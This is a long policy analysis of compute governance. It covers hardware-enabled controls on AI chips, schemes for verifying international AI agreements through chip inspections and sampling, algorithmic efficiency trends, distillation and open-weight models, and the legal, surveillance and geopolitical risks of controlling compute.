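With **expiring licences**, a chip would run for a set time or number of operations, then stop until its owner got a new signed permission. If a licence lasted 90 days and the chip had a useful life of five years, the buyer of a smuggled chip would get at most 5% of that life. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Kulp and colleagues, examines a version that works without a constant internet connection.

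This is effectively a kill switch, and Nvidia's warning is a strong objection to it. A thief who obtained the signing key could issue unlimited licences. A government could refuse renewals in a trade dispute, and a mistake could shut down hospitals' computers along with a rogue developer's. Foreign customers would have good reason to avoid such chips.

**Limits on linking** would leave each chip working but restrict how many others it could exchange data with at high speed, an approach RAND's study calls a "fixed set". A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes 32,000 H100s about 90 days. If chips could work together only in groups of 1,000, one group would need nearly eight years. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that controls on linking could also help protect model weights from theft.

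The limit would do little to restrict inference, because thousands of agents can run in separate groups. It would also encourage developers to find ways to train over slower links, as DeepSeek's engineers did to work around the H800's restricted connections.

### Flexible guarantees

Each of these designs fixes one rule in the hardware, and the right rule may change before the chip wears out. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, including Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, propose flexHEG, a system that could enforce different rules over time. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned the work.

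*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines the design's two main parts in detail. A separate "guarantee processor" would monitor the AI chip's work and check it against the current rules. In one version, the AI chip's data would have to pass through this processor, which would act as an interlock. A secure enclosure around the processor and the AI chip would detect attempts to open it and could respond by erasing the keys the chip needs to prove that it followed the rules. Engineers could build these parts into new chips or add some of them to existing ones.

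A rule might require a developer to submit its safety tests before starting a training run above some size. The processor could confirm that the tests had been submitted, but not whether they were any good. Updatable rules also create a political problem, since whoever can change the rules has power over every chip that follows them. Requiring several parties to sign each update would reduce the danger of abuse but slow urgent changes.

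The designs differ widely in readiness:

| Design | What it would add | Readiness at the end of 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-based location check | A chip's rough location | H100 prototype; Nvidia's own tool in use | Doesn't show who is using the chip |
| Hardware fingerprint | Identification without a stored key | Test on 24 chips | Slow, and nobody has proved it secure |
| Signed usage records | The amount and type of work | Chips can sign data, but the records are not secure enough | Owners may alter the firmware |
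| Expiring licences | A way to stop smuggled chips | Proposal | Works as a kill switch |
| Limits on linking | A cap on the size of a cluster | Proposal | Hardly affects inference |
| FlexHEG | Rules that can change over time | Detailed designs | Needs new hardware that resists its own owner |

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argued that AI chips already have much of the functionality such controls need, but that it isn't secure enough against a determined attacker. That still seems right. Most phone makers protect a device for its owner, whereas these designs have to work when the owner is the attacker and has months of unsupervised access to the chip.

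New designs would also leave existing chips unchanged. The world's computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If it kept growing at that rate and every new chip had the controls, older chips would make up 38% of the total after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. The older chips would still be enough for a large training run using 32,000 H100s, since companies already owned about 600 times that many H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

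## Could compute monitoring verify an international AI agreement?

A government that limits its own AI developers will want to know that rival governments are limiting theirs, and to prove its own compliance without handing over model weights, training data or military plans. No agreement between the United States and China yet provides for either. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how even their November understanding on military AI will work.

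Compute monitoring checks how many chips a rival has and how it has used them, rather than what its AI can do, which is much harder to determine. Self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks, as *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, notes.

### Shavit's scheme

Many later proposals build on a design by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model), assumes that a developer would break the rules if it could still look innocent. The scheme works like this:

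1. At random moments, about once every ten days, a chip's firmware pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the copy changes at all, and stores the hash where the owner can't alter it.
2. For each training run the developer keeps a "transcript", which contains the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and the weights at regular intervals. The developer gives the inspector only hashes of the transcript. This commits it to one account of the run without revealing the contents.
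3. The inspector picks chips at random from a register of all chips and their owners. At the data centre or a neutral site, the inspector checks each chip's serial number, looks for tampering and reads the stored hashes.
4. The developer says which transcript explains each hash. On a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no connection to the outside, they re-run a few short stretches of the training and compare the results with the saved weights.
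5. If the transcript holds up, programs on the same cluster test whether the run obeyed the rules, for example on total compute or on the type of data. The inspector learns the answer but never sees the data or weights.

The copies have to be made at random times because a developer that knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each copy. The comparison in step 4 has to allow for small differences, since tiny hardware errors make otherwise identical runs diverge.

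### How many chips to check

The arithmetic is the same as for random recalls of chips. If 1% of records are false, the chance that 300 random checks find at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This chance is the same whether the register has 100,000 records or 10 million. But the calculation assumes that the register is complete, that the developer can't predict or influence which records are chosen, and that inspectors recognize every false record they see. If they recognized only half of them, the chance would fall to 78%.

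It also assumes that the cheater used 1% of the chips. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, or 0.16% of the 20 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025. Checking 300 chips would give a 38% chance of finding one of them, and a 95% chance would require checking about 1,900.

Shavit's full formula also allows for how often chips save records and how soon the inspector wants to know. For a 90% chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end, it comes to roughly

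checks per year ≈ 885 × (H100s in the world) ÷ (H100-days the run takes)

The 885 is 365 days × 2.30 ÷ 0.95. The 2.30 comes from the 90% target, and 0.95 is the chance that a chip has saved at least one record in 30 days. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. For 20 million H100s running at full speed, that gives:

| Limit on a training run | H100-days to reach it | Checks per year | Inspectors |
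|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 1.2 million | 15,000 | 15 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 120,000 | 150,000 | 150 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 12,000 | 1.5 million | 1,500 |

Enforcing a limit of 10^25 FLOP looks feasible, given that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021, but the number of inspectors has to grow in line with the world's compute. Sampling is not useful at 10^22 FLOP, because four H100s could finish the run in a month and inspectors would have to check about half of all chips every month to find one of the four. The guarantee covers only runs at least twice as large as the limit, since a record from before a run passes the limit can't show a violation.

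The hardest unsolved problem is forgery. A developer might construct a false transcript that leads to the recorded weights, and researchers have already defeated an earlier, less demanding version of this test. Shavit suggests defences such as requiring every run to start from random weights generated from a short published number, so that nobody could report one long run as several short ones. Inspectors could also keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. But nobody has shown that any of these methods is secure.

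Firmware also can't reliably distinguish AI training from other work, so some chips would have to be exempt. The scheme would then show only that the chips an owner had submitted for monitoring had not been used to break the rules.

### Adding other kinds of evidence

Later designs rely less on the chip. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues propose six sources of evidence, which they call layers:

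- security features built into the chips
- taps that copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use, to check that the declared jobs account for all of it
- whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

They think each layer could eventually verify an agreement by itself, so the layers would back each other up. If three layers each independently caught 60% of violations, together they would catch about 94% (1 − 0.4^3). Real layers would do worse because their failures are related. For example, a state that can silence whistleblowers can also coach its engineers before an interview.

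Power and network measurements are weaker evidence than they may seem. Ansari cites software that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but the data centre operators were not trying to fool it. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless jobs, 10,000 harmless jobs a day would produce 500 false alarms.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, suggests "compute accounting", in which a chip owner explains how its chips were used until too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. Over 90 days, 10,000 H100s provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If the limit is 10^25 FLOP, a run of that size takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, so the owner has to account for 68% of the total. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, it has to account for 97%, which leaves little room for broken chips, idle time or secret government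 work.

Inspectors would check these accounts by re-running a sample of the declared jobs. Rivals may struggle to agree on a cluster they both trust for this. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, tries to avoid this problem. Taps record the data centre's traffic, each side re-runs the work on computers it trusts, and the two sides compare results under rules that protect confidential data. Cankaya designed the system so that existing data centres could add it quickly.

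Scher and Thiergart also favor limiting connections between groups of chips, for example by letting each group of 128 exchange very little data with the outside. Chips that train a model together have to keep sharing updates to its parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each, one full set of updates is 200 gigabytes. A group that generates 100,000 tokens of text per second sends out only about 400 kilobytes per second. If its connection were limited to that rate, sending one set of updates would take nearly six days, and training needs many thousands of sets. Developers could compress the updates or share them less often, so the limit would need a wide safety margin.

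### What is ready

| Method | What exists | What somebody still has to build | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras in declared data centres | Practice from nuclear treaties | An agreement on access, and a trained staff | Could start at once |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Precedents in other fields | Protection from the witness's own government | Little preparation |
| Register of new chips | Few factories to watch; makers' sales records | A shared register, and a search for chips already sold | No firm estimate |
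| Slow links between groups of chips | Most of the technology | Small changes to equipment, and inspections to confirm them | No firm estimate |
| Monitoring devices added to existing chips | Designs and some parts | Devices that resist tampering, and software to analyse the data | Under two years to design and test one version, then installation |
| Secure meters inside chips | Counters that the owner can alter | New chips that resist their owners | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread |

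The estimates for inspections and added devices come from Scher and Thiergart, who warn that most of the mechanisms they studied need years of research. Baker and colleagues judge that whistleblower programmes could start soonest, though how well they work depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are. The estimate for meters, which Ansari cites, is that enough chips would have secure meters between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if chipmakers began in January 2027.

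The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wrote in August 2026 that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world worked on technical verification of AI. A month earlier, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" AI development. The think tank proposes a consortium of government and industry that would lend researchers hardware to test, build a fully verifiable data centre, and pay prizes to teams that cheat on mock agreements without getting caught. It argues that without better tools, governments that want a reliable agreement would have to depend on mass inspections or shut down data centres, so a plan to pace AI development could in practice halt it.

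### Draft treaties

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition under American and Chinese leadership with these rules:

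- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored facility. (Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025.)
- Members restrict research that would make AI more capable or undermine the checks.

People could keep using existing models, including many trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving the problem of controlling such systems. Members would enforce the rules with export controls and sanctions, and could disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort.

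The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. At 40% of top speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, and about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins. A small secret cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule, but would take too long to break the ban for the result to be useful.

Better algorithms would erode these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. To keep the same level of safety, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall below a single chip within three years, and after that governments would have to monitor home computers. This is their main reason for restricting research, though they admit that such restrictions are controversial and normally a bad idea. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the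 relevant skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. But research leaves far less physical evidence than a data centre does, and a government that tracks its scientists could misuse the information.

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency measures.

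Other proposals would leave more room for AI development. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) combines national laws that depend on compute with an international inspection agency, an agreement on chips modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and a joint project among American allies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" that would use registers of chips, offline licences, and chips that stop after a set amount of work.

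### Chips that nobody has declared

All of these drafts depend on finding the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that most focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get lower.

Koopmanschap and Barten draw their evidence from Epoch AI's public data. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to a company, but had located the buildings for only 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites and used only public sources, so intelligence agencies could find many more. But Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

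Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The limit in MIRI's draft agreement is less than 1/600 of that size. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s could train a model using 10^24 FLOP in three days, 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, or 10^26 FLOP in more than nine months.

New chips are easier to control because few factories make them. If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would mainly need to search for hidden chips when the agreement began, and any they missed would slowly become obsolete. This favours an early start, since the number of chips already sold grows every year.

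### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Supporters of a treaty often call for an "IAEA for AI". The IAEA checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons.

Critics' main objection is that violations would be hard to detect. Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium and find traces of enriched uranium by wiping surfaces with a cloth. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no comparable measurement would reveal a dangerous AI system before it does harm. This is a strong objection to a treaty about what models can do, but a weaker one to a limit on compute, because chips and electricity are physical too. Nuclear inspections have also been less reliable than the comparison suggests. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the programme's discovery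 depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers.

Nuclear technology and AI both have civilian value, and the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries civilian nuclear technology if they accept inspections. A similar offer of AI chips could attract countries that can't make their own, but it would do little for the United States, which already has most of them. AI is also useful to far more businesses than nuclear power is, so strict limits would cost more, and inspections could expose trade secrets.

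For now, an AI agreement would be easier to verify than a nuclear one in one respect, because a few American companies own most of the world's AI compute. By Shavit's count, nine countries have nuclear weapons and 33 have nuclear power. But the IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, while an AI treaty would have to bind the two leading powers. The START treaties, under which Americans and Russians inspected each other's missiles, are a closer precedent. Uppsala University (2026) warns that states tend not to demand special inspections when the suspected state has a powerful protector. It suggests that unusual readings from monitoring equipment should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

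AI changes much faster than nuclear weapons technology. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, and that figure will stay about the same because it depends on physics. If the compute needed for a dangerous model falls threefold a year, it falls 243-fold in five years. Enforcement would also have to be faster, because a large training run takes about three months. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that inspectors found Iran in breach of its obligations but that the consequences took decades to arrive.

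People disagree about how much harm a single missed violation could do. A few hidden warheads would not overturn the balance between countries that have thousands. A secretly trained model might give its owner a modest advantage, or, if MIRI's researchers are right, it might end in human extinction. The greater the potential harm, the more reliable the checks have to be. In the simple model of whether to join a treaty, suppose that checks catch 95% of cheating in time. If a country would lose nine times as much from undetected cheating as it would gain from mutual restraint, it should join if it is more than 31% sure that its rival will comply. If the loss would be a thousand times the gain, it has to be more than 98% sure. However, a country that fears extinction should also count the danger of having no treaty, which this model sets at zero.

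### Optimists and sceptics

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments with enough political will could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, because inspectors with physical access can make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect determined states to get around the hardware checks until much more research is done. Belfield defends the IAEA against the charge that it has failed and argues that an AI agency, like the IAEA, could take on duties gradually.

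Ansari is more doubtful, because the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least developed, and chip production may be less concentrated by the time those mechanisms are ready. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that without something like nuclear material to measure, an IAEA for AI would copy the institution without the knowledge that makes it work. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker also sees a political obstacle, because states are probably less willing to accept burdensome checks for AI than for nuclear weapons, though that could change if the risks become more pressing.

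Much of the disagreement is about the size of the limit. Inspectors could probably verify a ban on training runs well above 10^26 FLOP within a few years, since a violator would have to hide tens of thousands of chips or train very slowly. Verifying a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require nearly complete knowledge of where the world's chips are, which nobody has. The higher limit is easier to verify but would do less for safety, because it permits nearly every model that exists today.

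Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on these questions together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss human oversight, technical proofs and monitored infrastructure as complementary approaches. They say it will take more research and testing to find arrangements both countries could accept.

Better technology may not settle how much uncertainty a government will tolerate. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to police a ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about acceptable doubt and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that required inspections. A first AI treaty might make a similar compromise by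 limiting only the largest training runs in declared data centres and leaving smaller runs and hidden chips for later.

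## What could weaken control of compute, and what harm could it do?

A treaty that limited only the largest training runs would leave smaller runs unrestricted, and these can achieve more every year because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The speed of this improvement largely determines how long limits on compute stay useful.

In the best-known estimate, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which is a nearly threefold drop each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the estimate draws on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, and that the halving time could be anywhere from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At threefold a year, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have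 taken about 1,000 in 2024, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out.

Newer estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts the results of 38 tests on a single scale and estimates about sixfold a year. Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) was tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and fiftyfold. This guess includes post-training, which the 2024 estimate left out. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold by following the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. Those are the right models to follow if the concern is imitators, but such trend lines are usually based on only a handful of models.

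Small developers may gain much less than these averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed innovations from a small model one at a time to measure their contributions. They could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. Most of the difference seems to come from changes that help larger models more, chiefly the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites yearly gains of 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold at the frontier. But Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to runs about 100,000 times larger.

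If the compute needed for a capability falls r-fold a year, the time until something that now takes 10^26 FLOP takes only 10^24 is

ln 100 ÷ ln r years

At threefold a year that is 4.2 years, and at tenfold it is two.

| Estimate | Fall in compute per year | Years from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* | 1.5-fold | 11.4 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3-fold | 4.2 |
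| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6-fold | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold (range 2 to 50) | 2.0 (range 6.6 to 1.2) |
| MIRI | 16-fold to 60-fold | 1.7 to 1.1 |

A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 320 H100s for 90 days, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 an hour. A run of this size would be below every current threshold for extra safety duties. Shavit's inspection scheme would need about 1,500 inspectors to enforce a limit at that level, compared with 15 at 10^26 FLOP.

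International institutions have taken longer to build than all but the slowest of these estimates would allow. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, count 11 years from the first American plan for international control of nuclear material, in 1946, to the start of the IAEA. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, it would fall about 177,000-fold in that time.

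### Leaders still get there first

Efficiency also helps the developers with the most compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes an access effect, in which more developers can afford any given capability, and a performance effect, in which each developer can do more with the same budget. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, but by then the leading companies had moved on to large language models.

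The largest developers will therefore probably be the first to create a dangerous capability, so a government that oversees them would get some warning. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would need about two years to catch up if progress is tenfold a year, or about four years if it is threefold. In that time, software companies could fix the flaws that a hacking model exploits. Pilz and colleagues think oversight of large developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

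The leaders' advantage may even grow. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year, while a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. If both trends continue, the compute gap between the leaders and a developer with a fixed budget will widen more than threefold a year.

But a lead gives little protection if a fixed level of skill is enough to do harm. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so better programs add almost nothing. If designing a pathogen has a similar ceiling, small developers will eventually reach it, and the leader's better model might not find a cure for a pathogen that a weaker model helped to make.

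Some specialized models don't need much compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by Heim, Anderljung and colleagues of the 2024 report by Sastry and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaFold 2. It predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, and its developers trained it with less than 10^23 FLOP. A compute threshold low enough to cover dangerous models of that size would also cover many harmless ones.

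### How much does distillation explain?

A developer can also catch up by training on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a developer can distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 into a smaller model with about 4 billion tokens, about 1/4,000 of the text Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. On a difficult mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

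Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. It also helps a company catch up more than it helps it overtake, since the stronger model has to exist first.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek first released V3 and R1 months before GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1.

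AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the dispute over how much distillation matters. An American official said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities to industry. In one case, researchers in Shanghai turned about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. The review establishes that distillation is common but doesn't settle how much of China's progress it explains.

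Chinese models trail American ones by less than the American lead in compute would suggest, as if Chinese developers got about 2.3 times as much out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that distillation could account for all of that difference, but better engineering could too, so the size of the gap doesn't show whether distillation is the cause.

Chip controls can't prevent distillation, because it depends on access to models. American developers can watch for suspicious accounts, as the agencies recommend, or keep their best models to themselves, which would lose them customers.

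### Open-weight models

Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't have to train it. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. A small developer that would need two to four years to catch up through its own training can therefore catch up in a few months once another company publishes the weights of a comparable model.

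General test scores may exaggerate how close open models are to the leading models in the most dangerous skills. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that Chinese AI was 6 to 12 months behind in hacking. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those benchmarks don't necessarily measure hacking, so Amodei's estimate and the benchmark results could both be right.

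In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, rates releasing a model's weights as almost impossible to reverse. Weights are easy to copy, so even if every owner deleted a dangerous model, nobody could prove that no copies remained.

Running open models also gets cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that better algorithms alone cut the price of reaching a given score on a difficult science test by a factor of about 3.2 each year. Controls on inference compute could still limit how many copies someone runs, but the same chips would be able to run more copies over time.

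The four-month gap may not last, because it depends on what companies choose to publish. Epoch AI notes that Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed models and that Meta has wavered. Open weights also have benefits, such as letting independent researchers examine a model. A duty to test models before publishing their weights would address the danger more directly than a limit on chips.

### Scattered training and chips already sold

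Developers may learn to train large models across many small sites instead of one data centre. This would make a run harder to spot from a satellite, but it wouldn't reduce the number of chips needed. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would still take at least 32,000 H100s, or 2,000 sites with 16 chips each, and slow connections between sites would probably raise that number. Existing legal thresholds would still apply, since they are based on a run's total compute, wherever it takes place.

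The problem is greater for a strict treaty that leaves small clusters unmonitored. Barnett suggests capping the memory of such clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring begins. Either measure would affect a larger number of ordinary businesses.

Chips already sold are harder to track than new ones, which come from a few factories. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips if they expect a limit, and might refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres. Delay also adds to the stock that must be tracked. If the world's capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, anyone starting a register at the end of 2026 will have to find about 52 million H100-equivalents, up from 20 million a year earlier.

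Better algorithms let the same chips train a more capable model each year, even as those chips fall behind newer ones. A hidden cluster that is harmless when a treaty begins might therefore no longer be harmless five years later.

All of this matters most for the kind of agreement Barnett wants to keep possible, in which governments could halt dangerous training altogether. Barnett acknowledges that rules based on liability or company reports depend less on finding every chip.

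### Surveillance of lawful computing

Most people and companies that use a lot of compute do nothing dangerous with it. A regulator that collected records of their work could expose trade secrets or personal data, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of people who can see the records. Heim and colleagues propose limiting identity checks to direct buyers of large amounts of cloud compute, and basing the checks on information the seller already has.

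High thresholds are the safeguard that governments have tried most, and those in the EU and California exempt nearly everyone. But as algorithms improve, a government has to lower its threshold to keep covering the same capability, which means monitoring more lawful users. If it leaves the threshold unchanged, its rules become weaker.

Narrow data collection has less of a track record. Bernabei and colleagues suggest that a chip should report only a few facts, such as whether a training run has passed a threshold, and not the training data. They would also allow snapshots of the model's weights, which is not narrow collection, because anyone with a full set of weights has the model. Shavit's scheme would avoid this by storing only a short fingerprint of the weights. No government has yet required such reports from chips, and the two American reporting rules proposed in 2024 never took effect.

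### What agencies may demand

American courts have generally let the government require businesses to keep records. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a law that makes banks record transactions and report large ones. In 2015 it struck down a Los Angeles rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on the spot, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. Courts would probably uphold a reporting duty for cloud companies if it followed the bank law and let companies challenge a demand before complying.

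It is less clear whether an agency can make a company build something new. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple help it unlock a terrorist's iPhone. Apple objected, and the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court could hear the dispute. Bernabei and colleagues note that this left the legal question open, and they expect companies to resist chip monitoring for similar reasons.

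Congress could give an agency clearer legal authority by passing a specific statute, as it did in 1994 when it required telephone companies to make sure their networks could be wiretapped. A regulator that relied on an older, vaguer law would run a greater risk of losing in court, because the Supreme Court decided in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

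### Power over who may compute

Anyone who can grant or refuse compute has power over businesses, universities and political opponents. Heim and colleagues warn of corruption, of companies gaining control of their regulators, and of authoritarian governments becoming harder to remove. The concentration that makes chips easy to govern adds to this danger. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and requiring them to check their customers would give them more influence over smaller rivals.

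The proposed remedies are familiar from other kinds of regulation and include public comment on draft rules, court appeals, internal inspectors, whistleblower protection and published reports. American chip controls don't guarantee the first two, which are among the most important, because Congress exempted export rules from the usual requirement for public comment and from most court challenges.

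Another idea, so far only a proposal, is to divide the power so that a very large training run could start only if several parties approved it. Heim and colleagues compare this to the existing locks that prevent one person from using nuclear weapons alone.

Rules can also outlast the reason for them. A list of controlled chips or a compute threshold can become outdated within a few years, so Heim and colleagues recommend regular reviews. An expiry date is a stronger safeguard, since the rule ends unless legislators renew it. But it does little if the government can continue the same rule under another law. When the US Export Administration Act lapsed in 2001, for example, presidents kept its export controls in force under emergency powers until Congress passed a replacement in 2018.

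### Objections to using chips for rivalry

Surveillance, abuse of power and outdated rules are dangers of any compute governance, even if it treats every country alike. Other objections concern how the United States uses chip controls now. One way to separate the two is to ask which objections would remain if a buyer in any country could get chips by meeting the same safety conditions.

Some unequal access would remain. France's AI Commission complained that Biden's order strengthened American dominance by "slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities", as Bernabei and colleagues report. Equal conditions would answer that complaint, but poorer countries would still struggle to afford chips and the cost of proving compliance. One safeguard is to exempt small purchases. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let buyers in most countries order about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, but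 the government dropped the rule before it applied. Another safeguard is an international agency that would inspect how AI is used and share out its benefits, but nobody has set one up.

The United States has offered its partners American AI as an alternative to building their own. In June 2026 an American official, Jacob Helberg, announced that 35 countries had signed a declaration on "AI opportunity", and called the push for homegrown AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive". Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), which reports his remarks, also quotes Saif Khan, a former adviser to the commerce secretary. Khan expects growing demands for AI sovereignty to lead much of the world to favour Chinese open-weight models, at least at the margin. Countries that adopt them would depend less on American developers, and would therefore be less bound by any safety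 conditions attached to those developers' models.

Retaliation mostly results from rivalry. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. These materials have uses in chips and weapons. China suspended the ban during a trade truce in November 2025. Its commerce ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies over distillation, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. Chip controls also give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Equal conditions would weaken that reason, though China might still refuse to depend on chips that an American agency could withhold.

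A more targeted control might provoke less retaliation. Heim and colleagues suggest exporting chips that can connect to only a few others, though nobody sells such chips yet. Buyers could use them for most purposes but not for very large training runs.

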